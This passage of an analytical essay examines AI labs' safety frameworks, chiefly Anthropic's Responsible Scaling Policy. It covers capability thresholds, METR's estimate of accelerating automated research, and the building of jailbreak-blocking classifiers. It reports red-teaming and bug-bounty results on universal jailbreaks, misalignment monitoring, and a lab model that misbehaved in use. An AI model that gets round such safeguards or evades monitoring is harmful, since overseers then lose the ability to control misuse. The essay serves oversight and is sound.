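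| OpenAI, first version, 2023 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | A score of low, medium, high or critical for each danger | No release above medium after safeguards; no further development above high |
| OpenAI, version 2, 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Written descriptions of two levels, High and Critical | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
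| Google DeepMind, first version, 2024 | Autonomy; biological weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Critical Capability Levels, with early-warning tests | A response plan covering security and deployment |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Critical Capability Levels, set at the least ability needed for a severe harm | Mitigations, with conditions for halting release or development |

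The companies have moved in different directions. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger, while Google DeepMind began tracking manipulation. Both still tie safeguards to described levels of capability, though OpenAI requires only that those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves the company to judge what is sufficient. Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing tests with arguments.

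### Why Anthropic gave up preset tests

Anthropic came closest to a mechanical rule in 2023. Besides the sixfold margin, its first policy specified that elicitation should use 1% as much computing power as training the model had. In October 2024 the company replaced these figures with general requirements, such as matching the effort a real adversary would probably make.

The policy's change log gives the reasons. Tests chosen in advance might miss a new danger or give a false alarm when a model was still far from the real threshold. The best tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic concluded that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be, so the sixfold figure had been more precise than the science justified.

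Anthropic also extended its testing interval from three months to six. It had been testing after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model, and found that such frequent testing took time teams could have spent testing more thoroughly or improving their methods. This is direct evidence that written rules can distort safety work, although the company noticed and fixed the problem within about a year.

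The first policy had also treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. Anthropic later said it had chosen this threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threats. It then decided that the level of ability it had described did not justify ASL-3 safeguards. A model that reached that level would now trigger only further testing and faster preparation.

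Anthropic replaced preset tests with a requirement that staff make a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. This was stricter in one respect, because an inconclusive result no longer counted in the model's favour. But staff had to decide which evidence to include, and executives had to decide whether it was good enough. The current policy relies on judgment even more. In it, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and asks developers for a "strong argument" that the danger is contained. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and thinks it would probably be best for third parties to judge.

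### The threshold for automated research

AI that does AI research could speed up its own development, and Anthropic fears that every other danger its policy covers might then arrive very quickly. A threshold for this would ideally give an early warning that a layperson could understand. The company has found such a threshold difficult to write.

In October 2024, Anthropic first defined its threshold for AI research as the ability to do the job of an entry-level researcher who worked remotely. That job is a familiar standard, but a model doesn't develop the way a junior employee does. It may write code far better than a new graduate and still choose poor experiments, so it could speed up research a great deal without being able to do the whole job. In March 2025, Anthropic separated the automation of entry-level work from a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

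METR (2026) found a similar weakness in Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the risk from automated research was low. METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

Under a later definition, AI would reach the threshold if it could compress two years of progress into one. This shifted attention from one model's abilities to the speed of the whole field or company, which is closer to the actual danger. It also raised questions about which two years to use as the baseline, how to measure progress, and what to do if progress sped up for reasons other than AI.

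Version 3.4 answers some of these questions. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also do so if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research and the fastest rate it has seen without such a contribution over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

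Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of growth into one. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training and the efficiency of algorithms each triple every year, so effective compute grows 9-fold (3 × 3). At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a single year, not 18-fold.

In the same example, if computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain (81 ÷ 3). Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, AI would have to help the company make three years of algorithmic progress in one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, reaches a similar speedup of about two and a half to three times.

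Cotra then asks how much faster researchers would have to work. They need time to think of ideas and computing power to test them. In a simple economic model where labour and computing power matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling output without extra computing power therefore takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI causes, she estimates that the required speed-up is roughly four to nine times. The requirement rises over time because the easy discoveries run out sooner, and she guesses that it is now about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

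These numbers depend heavily on the model, as Cotra acknowledges, and the required speed-up would be even greater if experiments mattered more than labour. But they show why Anthropic warns that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. AI will probably have transformed a company's research before the company crosses this threshold.

Anthropic made another clarification in July 2026. If AI progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools, and the tools only kept it at its usual pace, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. AI would be responsible for much of the progress, but there might be no reason to expect further acceleration. This fits the danger the company has in mind, a runaway process in which AI improves AI. However, a company could rely heavily on AI to do its research without meeting the threshold. Anthropic admits in the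 change log that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### METR's estimate and Anthropic's declaration

METR made the most detailed outside attempt to measure the acceleration. It had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Donations fund METR, which takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

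METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate, and would not have been surprised if the true speedup was close to 1.3x or 3x.

The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The policy's threshold of two falls inside both ranges, so the measurements cannot establish whether the company was above or below it.

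The estimate also depends on which models the analyst includes. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once it included recent models that Anthropic had used only internally. Someone looking at public models alone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the pace did not change lastingly. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later gain, or that Anthropic tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals did.

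The definition also requires AI to be a substantial cause of the faster pace, so measuring the pace is not enough. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress even if people do all the research. METR thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

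Readers can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

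Anthropic and METR had already disagreed about how to describe Anthropic's position in the summer. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one of the indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

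METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then, although most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who had seen only the public report on progress up to October, thought it looked as if Anthropic had crossed it. The three months between July and October explain part of the difference. The rest comes from comparing an uncertain estimate with a definition that requires several separate judgments.

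*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a passage on this question in the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its general pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had seen current models do.

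One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

There is good reason to let expectations count, because benchmark scores show how fast research was going some months ago, and a company that waits for them to confirm an acceleration may learn of it too late to prepare. But relying on expectations also makes the decision much harder for anyone else to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and it had kept METR from publishing forecasts about future models.

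The practical consequences of the declaration were also unclear. Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment in February, so meeting the threshold did not oblige it to stop. The policy instead lists measures the company plans to take, such as unusually ambitious security projects and systematic assessments of its models' alignment. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that Anthropic had declared its current security projects complete by October. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against Claude's constitution, its public statement of how the model should behave, because the checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Anthropic retired the goal that included these checks while it reconsidered which goals would help alignment most.

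The threshold also affects when a heavily redacted Risk Report needs outside review, because this requirement applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold. But Anthropic declared that its rate of progress had met the threshold, while saying that its newest released model had not. The wording does not make clear whether any existing model now counts as highly capable. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications, and on 2 December its policy page still listed the July version as current.

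### Biology and the zone of ambiguity

Anthropic describes its models as being in a "zone of ambiguity" on biological weapons, even though these were supposed to be an easier case because the danger is more familiar and researchers can run experiments on it. The models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But the results don't establish that the risk is high either, because passing a test of biological knowledge doesn't show that someone could use the model to make a weapon.

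Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A negative result would therefore provide little evidence about the newest model, and people would have been using the old model for months before a positive result arrived.

Taken literally, the threshold's wording also covers too much. It refers to models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. A model that clearly explains a laboratory technique or spots the mistake in a student's procedure gives significant help with many projects, and so does a good textbook. Anthropic's current version limits the threshold to weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, but it doesn't specify what the user could have achieved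 without the model.

Other companies have tried to supply that comparison. In the versions of their policies that METR collected, OpenAI compares what a novice could do with a model's help to what they could do with unlimited access to tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind counts only the harm expected beyond a baseline without generative AI. These definitions are easier to test, because researchers can give one group the model and restrict the other to older tools. Researchers still have to decide how large a difference is "meaningful", OpenAI's word, and whether volunteers doing harmless tasks are a good guide to what a terrorist could do.

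In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. The test is now whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic explains in footnotes that "few" means hundreds or so, that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and that the weapon's consequences would be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The new wording makes the danger much clearer, but the specialists themselves are still best placed to judge whether a model could replace one of them.

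When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had reached a capability threshold, it introduced the safeguards as a precaution. This made the ambiguity less important for its own models, but an uncertain result did little to help Anthropic persuade other companies and governments to act.

### How judgment moved into the verdict

Staff have been running out of tests for automated research that they can score objectively. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model completed two of three research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours. Few tests are harder than these, and longer ones are expensive to build and to compare with human work. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure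 even in public models.

Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Mythos Preview that its assessments relied increasingly on subjective judgment. One substitute for tests has been to ask its own staff, who use the models every day and may notice things that no benchmark covers. But people are bad at estimating how much a tool speeds them up. *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, discusses an earlier system card that reported a median self-estimated gain of twofold among heavy users. Commenters there doubted the figure, partly because a METR experiment had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

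METR made a similar criticism of the February Risk Report. It thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Informally surveying colleagues is much like how labs made decisions in 2019, but Anthropic now had to cite the survey in a published argument, where outsiders could criticize it as weak evidence.

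Thresholds, then, did not replace expert judgment. Labs needed judgment to choose and describe the dangers, and again to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. The current RSP reflects this by making the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The most mechanical parts of the original policy, the preset tests and the fixed margin, lasted only about a year. Clearer definitions reduced some disagreements but could not make up for poor measurements.

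Even so, the thresholds seem to have improved the discussion. METR could object that "not yet by a factor of 2" understated the acceleration because Anthropic had committed to that number. Cotra could set out the definition, compare it with METR's findings and say publicly that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold. If the policy had referred only to rapid progress, METR and Anthropic could have described the same evidence as worrying or reassuring without contradicting each other, so Anthropic could have avoided both criticisms.

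The July revision narrowed the threshold and took effect one week before the date for which METR later calculated a figure of 1.97. It is reasonable to suspect that a company will adjust a definition when its models get close to meeting it, since a declaration may be burdensome. But the revision excluded only a situation in which AI progress was steady or slowing, whereas Anthropic's was speeding up, and the company declared the threshold met four months later. The change log also records what changed and why, so readers can judge the reason for themselves.

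The RSP was only partly responsible for the November declaration. It supplied the definition that Anthropic applied, but the statement appeared in a filing for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies that sell shares to the public have a legal duty to disclose serious risks. Under the RSP alone, Anthropic could apparently have waited for its next Risk Report, which was not due until February 2027.

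## What labs did differently because of written policies

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It had been preparing them for at least a year, and people who worked on them have written that the RSP was the reason. This is the strongest case of a written policy changing what a lab did. The RSP also had less welcome effects on Anthropic's security work and on how its staff approached the next threshold.

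### Building the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic applied the new safeguards to Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. As the company explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model was far enough below the threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, but had improved on some related tasks. Anthropic therefore decided to protect its next most advanced model even if test results did not yet require it, so that it would be ready in time and could start learning from its mistakes. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

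The RSP set the goal of making the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. It listed seven criteria, including layered defences, red-teaming and quick repairs, but let Anthropic choose the methods. The company was most worried about people with basic scientific training who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks and made less effort to block single facts that anyone could look up.

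The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block harmful exchanges. Anthropic wrote rules describing prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. The classifier for answers updates its estimate of harm as Claude writes, so it can stop an answer partway through. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

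Some customers have legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous biology, so Anthropic created exemptions for organisations whose legitimacy, security and record it had checked. It also runs slower, more powerful classifiers on conversations afterwards to find jailbreaks that the live classifiers missed. Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials.

Anthropic also prepared a way to repair the classifiers quickly. When someone finds a new jailbreak, a language model writes many variations on it, and the company trains a new classifier on them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a trial on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. Training on variations of the first half cut the success rate of the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new classifier took less than an hour, though deploying it could take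 days. The new classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of the questions in a set of advanced biology problems, up from 17.9%.

Besides research, Karnofsky writes, the job required connecting the classifiers to the systems that serve customers, keeping them fast and cheap, handling complaints from people they blocked by mistake, ruling on requests for exemptions, and making sure that other companies selling access to Claude ran the same protections. The people who did this work were in different departments, with other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a policy some of them would have cooperated and others would not, and the defence would have been weak because so many things have to go right. Through the RSP, the company told everyone that it had chosen this goal. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments and took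 part in decisions that might endanger the goal.

An early test showed that a product can be unsafe even with a good classifier. One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the result came from an error in the serving system, which kept sending text for a short time after the classifier had flagged it.

Karnofsky is less certain that the goal deserved so much effort, and he concedes that the researchers might have found something better to do. He claims that the policy got a company to finish a difficult safety project, which is easier to support than the claim that the project was the best choice.

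### What the classifiers achieved and cost

Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported the first large test in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with the one a model without safeguards would give, and counted it as a success if it contained at least half as much relevant detail. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, but none contained a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions.

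Anthropic's prototype classifier refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the company could not have sold a product that used it. Sharma and colleagues then trained a less strict version and tested it with automated attacks. The four participants who completed the public challenge in early 2025 each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports one universal jailbreak from Anthropic's bug bounty.

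Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the versions that followed. The table gives the main results for each design.

| Design | Test | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 405 invited people, ten questions | No report succeeded on all ten | Refused about 44% of traffic |
| Less strict version | Automated attacks on chemical weapons questions | Fewer than 5% succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | 0.38 percentage points more refusals; 23.7% more computing |
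| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 attempts by people, eight questions | One universal jailbreak, after 100 hours | 50% more computing than the earlier classifiers |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 attempts by people | None fully universal in the bounty; experts outside it found some with automated tools | 5.4 times cheaper than the single classifier |
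| Two stages that also use signals from inside Claude | More than 1,700 hours of attacks by people | No universal jailbreak | Over 40 times cheaper than the single classifier; flagged 0.05% of traffic |

The last design needs little extra computing because it reuses calculations Claude makes while writing its answer. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, cites an Anthropic estimate that classifiers add about 1% to the computing needed for Opus 4 traffic.

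These results come from Anthropic's own researchers, and most of them do not describe the classifiers that customers got in May 2025. Those were smaller than the ones in the public challenge and refused fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be easier to break. In Anthropic's tests before launch, they blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that combined 25 biology questions with known jailbreak techniques. That is reassuring about known techniques but is little evidence about new ones. The later work is still good evidence of sustained effort. Cunningham and colleagues write that the cost of the earlier classifiers had made them less practical to use. A company that was free to drop them might have done so, but Anthropic had committed to running them, so it had a reason to make them cheaper.

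The RSP led Anthropic to build safeguards but did not specify how robust they had to be, so the company decided for itself when they were good enough. It said that people could reasonably interpret the standard in several ways, and chose one that required "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm. It expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Someone who wanted the standard to rule out such jailbreaks would consider this a failure, but Anthropic considered it a large improvement on 2023, when almost anyone could find one.

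### Security without an agreed goal

The RSP also required Anthropic to make its model weights harder to steal. The company reports adding more than 100 security controls, including restrictions on which programs could run on staff computers and more review of changes to sensitive code. The most experimental control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a low enough limit would make copying them slow, giving the security team a chance to notice a theft. Anthropic called its limits preliminary, but setting them had already forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which made intrusions easier to detect.

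The published figures don't make clear how much Anthropic's security effort grew. In May 2024 about 8% of its employees worked in security-adjacent areas, and the company expected the proportion to rise. A year later it gave the figure as 5.2%, just inside the 5% to 10% range it had anticipated in its policy. Anthropic was growing, so it may still have had more security staff than before. It may also have counted them differently. Karnofsky believes the policy made Anthropic build up its security capacity faster, which he considers a clear benefit.

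Karnofsky is less happy with where the effort went. Staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it meant that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such insiders, and Anthropic narrowed the text to exclude them explicitly before activating it. Karnofsky thinks the company probably met this easier standard even without the limits on outgoing data.

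He also fears that this work crowded out smaller fixes, but he thinks the limits were a reasonable bet. He takes some of the blame for emphasising the security of model weights so much. The written requirement had made one part of security more visible than the rest, although nobody had shown that it was the most important.

Requiring a second person's approval for access to model weights caused less trouble because Anthropic's software engineers, researchers, communications staff and finance staff were already used to having colleagues check their work. The company began applying this principle to the weights in 2024, along with time limits on access, and described the change as a "well-received extension" of its culture. By May 2025, employees had to identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, and their access expired automatically.

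The rule made an existing courtesy compulsory for the company's most valuable files, and staff needed little persuading that a second person's check was useful. Anthropic had already discussed two-party control in a July 2023 post, two months before it adopted the RSP, but the policy seems to have given the company a reason to finish putting it in place.

### Reasons not to cross the next threshold

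After Anthropic activated ASL-3, its staff had to prepare for ASL-4. The company had not defined that level in detail, but people generally understood that it would mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years.

Many departments had worked urgently to meet ASL-3, which was difficult but achievable. That urgency disappeared with ASL-4, because nobody knew how to start meeting it. Karnofsky writes that the staff could either gamble on drastic measures that would probably waste a lot of work, or improve security step by step and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

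Because the goal was unreachable, an uncertain test result also had different consequences for Anthropic. In May 2025 the company could treat Opus 4 as if it had crossed the threshold, because it had the safeguards and could afford to run them. At the next threshold, the same caution would have obliged it to pause or slow down. This is why Karnofsky felt pressure to conclude that models were below the threshold, and the same pressure applied to judging whether the safeguards were on course to be strong enough.

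He does not think Anthropic made an unreasonable decision, and no published case shows that it did. He was also arguing for a new policy that would remove the pressure, so he had a motive to stress it. But the rule created the incentive regardless of his motive, because the threat of a pause, which had helped to get ASL-3 built, now gave Anthropic a reason to avoid bad news.

### Having to explain each change

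The RSP also required Anthropic to explain in writing why it thought its safeguards were sufficient. The ASL-3 safeguards report was meant for the board as well as the public. Karnofsky, who worked on it, found that collecting information from many teams showed where the protections were weakest and which parts of the argument mattered most.

The report kept influencing decisions after publication. When staff discussed a new exemption or a change to the classifiers, someone often pointed out that they would have to justify it in the next update. Karnofsky likes this effect because it discourages changes that increase risk without ruling them out. An employee with a good reason to loosen a safeguard can still do so, but has to be able to state the reason.

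This kind of pressure does not depend on anyone agreeing that a model has crossed a threshold, and it gives assessors no motive to hide a problem from themselves. But it works best at protecting existing safeguards, and it would not have made six departments build the classifiers. It also relies on staff expecting a critical reader. The public version leaves out the details of the threat models and how the safeguards work on other companies' platforms, so outsiders can see that Anthropic gave an argument but cannot check all of it.

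By May 2024, Anthropic had noticed similar effects from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy gave managers a common basis for discussing staffing and schedules, and raised questions that might otherwise have gone undiscussed. A team assigned to challenge its colleagues' work told the board that the tests of Claude 3 Opus might not have revealed all of the model's capabilities. The company also set up an anonymous channel for employees to report suspected breaches of the RSP.

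### What other companies copied

Anthropic counts the spread of such policies among the RSP's successes. It points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks soon afterwards, and that some companies have built classifiers like its own to guard against biological weapons. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's account, but METR and the British government were also encouraging companies to write such policies, so Anthropic's example was one influence among several.

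A company can publish a similar document without doing similar work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' written frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

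A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The companies seem to have copied the kind of document more than its contents, since close copying of commitments would have brought the two columns much nearer to each other. The gap is widest in governance. Seven of the twelve frameworks got no credit for internal audit, and only Anthropic described an executive in charge of risk in any detail. A lack of scientific knowledge cannot explain these omissions, because companies could borrow governance methods from older industries.

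Other gaps may be harder to close. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their measures against losing control of an AI system were mostly plans for research. Many companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were more useful to the companies than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

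The scores depend on a demanding benchmark. Campos, an early critic of the RSP, co-wrote the study and helped develop the framework behind its criteria. The study also measures only whether a commitment appears in the text, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, so a lab may be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and published their reasons for all 780 scores so that others could dispute them.

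There is less evidence about what the other labs did. The closest parallel to Opus 4 is OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that it was treating the new agent as having High biological capability and activated the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The announcement came two months after Anthropic's decision, so OpenAI may have been responding to its own policy, to its competitor or to both.

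Other safeguards have spread without a clear link to a threshold. *Exstill* notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described how they screen the traffic to their models. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which exchanges a slower model should examine. It also monitors its Astra model for signs of misalignment whenever the model uses tools outside the company, which takes significant computing power. But a company might screen traffic for other reasons, such as satisfying customers, preventing ordinary abuse or avoiding a scandal. OpenAI added monitoring to its long-running internal model after the model had misbehaved in use, not because of a threshold. Anthropic's account mentions a similar framework at Google DeepMind but no launch that the framework changed.

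### Whether the policy was the cause

Nearly all the testimony that the RSP changed Anthropic's behaviour comes from insiders with a stake in such policies, especially Karnofsky. Anthropic also benefits if regulators and customers believe that its voluntary commitments work.

Some of the evidence predates the argument about the rewrite. In May 2024 Anthropic was already describing classifiers as part of its plan for meeting the ASL-3 standard. In January 2025 Sharma and colleagues stated in a footnote that they had done their work under the RSP's commitments. Nobody was using the classifiers to defend a weaker policy at the time, so Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the connection between the classifiers and the RSP afterwards.

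Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy and the company's safeguards against biological weapons may also have a common cause, since a company whose leaders and staff worry about these weapons is more likely both to write a policy on them and to build defences against them. Comparing Anthropic with a less worried company would therefore not show whether the policy or the worry led to the safeguards.

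Anthropic's first production classifiers offer weak evidence that the RSP directed its work. They covered biological weapons, which the RSP addressed, but not cyberattacks, for which it had no threshold. Biological weapons might have come first anyway, because they could kill so many people. By June 2026, however, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against cyberattacks too, although the RSP still had no threshold for them. By then the company had working classifiers, engineers who knew how to run them and customers who were used to them. The RSP may therefore have mattered most the first time, when the company had to build the classifiers and learn to run them, and no customer was asking it to prevent the danger.

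## Whether commitments held when they became costly

Building the ASL-3 safeguards was expensive, but Anthropic did it and still launched Claude Opus 4. A commitment is harder to keep when it would delay a launch, slow a training run or require something the company doesn't know how to do. Companies have sometimes missed requirements, reinterpreted them so that they didn't cover what the companies were doing, or rewritten them before they applied. In a few cases, a company and its critics still dispute whether it broke a commitment.

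### Anthropic's first year

In October 2024, Anthropic published the second version of its RSP and listed four ways it had fallen short of the first. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy (a model's ability to work alone) without amending the policy. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one field, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin.

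Anthropic reinterpreted its policy when it used new autonomy tasks. It thought the policy was ambiguous about whether this required an amendment first, and believed the new tasks better tested work that takes an expert two to eight hours. The other three cases were missed requirements, though Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

Anthropic's late tests are the easiest to excuse, because staff had used the extra days to improve their elicitation. The missing elicitation techniques matter more, because weak elicitation can hide a need for stronger safeguards. Anthropic had relied on observation and rough predictions for the margin because its methods could not produce confident predictions. It considered this acceptable while models were improving smoothly, but thought it might need numerical predictions later.

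Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking whether it complied with them. Tracking clearly improved, since staff began keeping a systematic record of gaps in elicitation. It is less clear whether the added flexibility reflected a lesson learned or a weaker commitment. After a three-day delay, Anthropic added three months to the interval between tests. It had a good reason, because rushing makes tests worse, but a company that only wanted to avoid another embarrassing lapse would have made the same change.

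Flexibility is easier to justify for the fixed margin, because even diligent staff could not have proved something they couldn't measure. But the old rule had forced Anthropic to admit that it could not tell how far its models were from one set of dangers. Once the company removed the margin, it no longer had a specific requirement that it would have to report missing.

Anthropic could compile this list of lapses only because its first policy was so specific. A company that had promised to test "regularly" and "thoroughly" could have done the same work and had no lapses to report. Counting admitted lapses therefore makes the companies with the most precise rules look worst.

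### Changes made just before a deadline

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote in the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", employees whom a government has recruited or coerced, from the threats it covered. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a government was involved. Eight days later Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time.

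Anthropic called this a minor revision and recorded it in the public change log. Its staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such people, so the amendment may have settled a real ambiguity. But the company chose the easier reading in the month it first had to meet the standard. Even if Anthropic had good security reasons for focusing on other attackers, an outsider could not tell this apart from weakening the standard in order to meet it.

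The Frontier Safety Roadmap provides a longer record of such changes because it consists of public goals with dates. In it, Anthropic (2026) writes that it will try to avoid making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". One early goal was to explore how the company could work under extreme security, including on isolated networks. The first phase was due on 15 May 2026, but ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September so that staff could work on a broad set of smaller security improvements instead.

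Karnofsky had wanted the new policy to allow this kind of change. The company judged that the smaller improvements would do more for safety, and said so. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of the postponed goal. It had built prototype environments and an inventory of the controls it would need, but had not focused on the physical security measures also mentioned in the goal.

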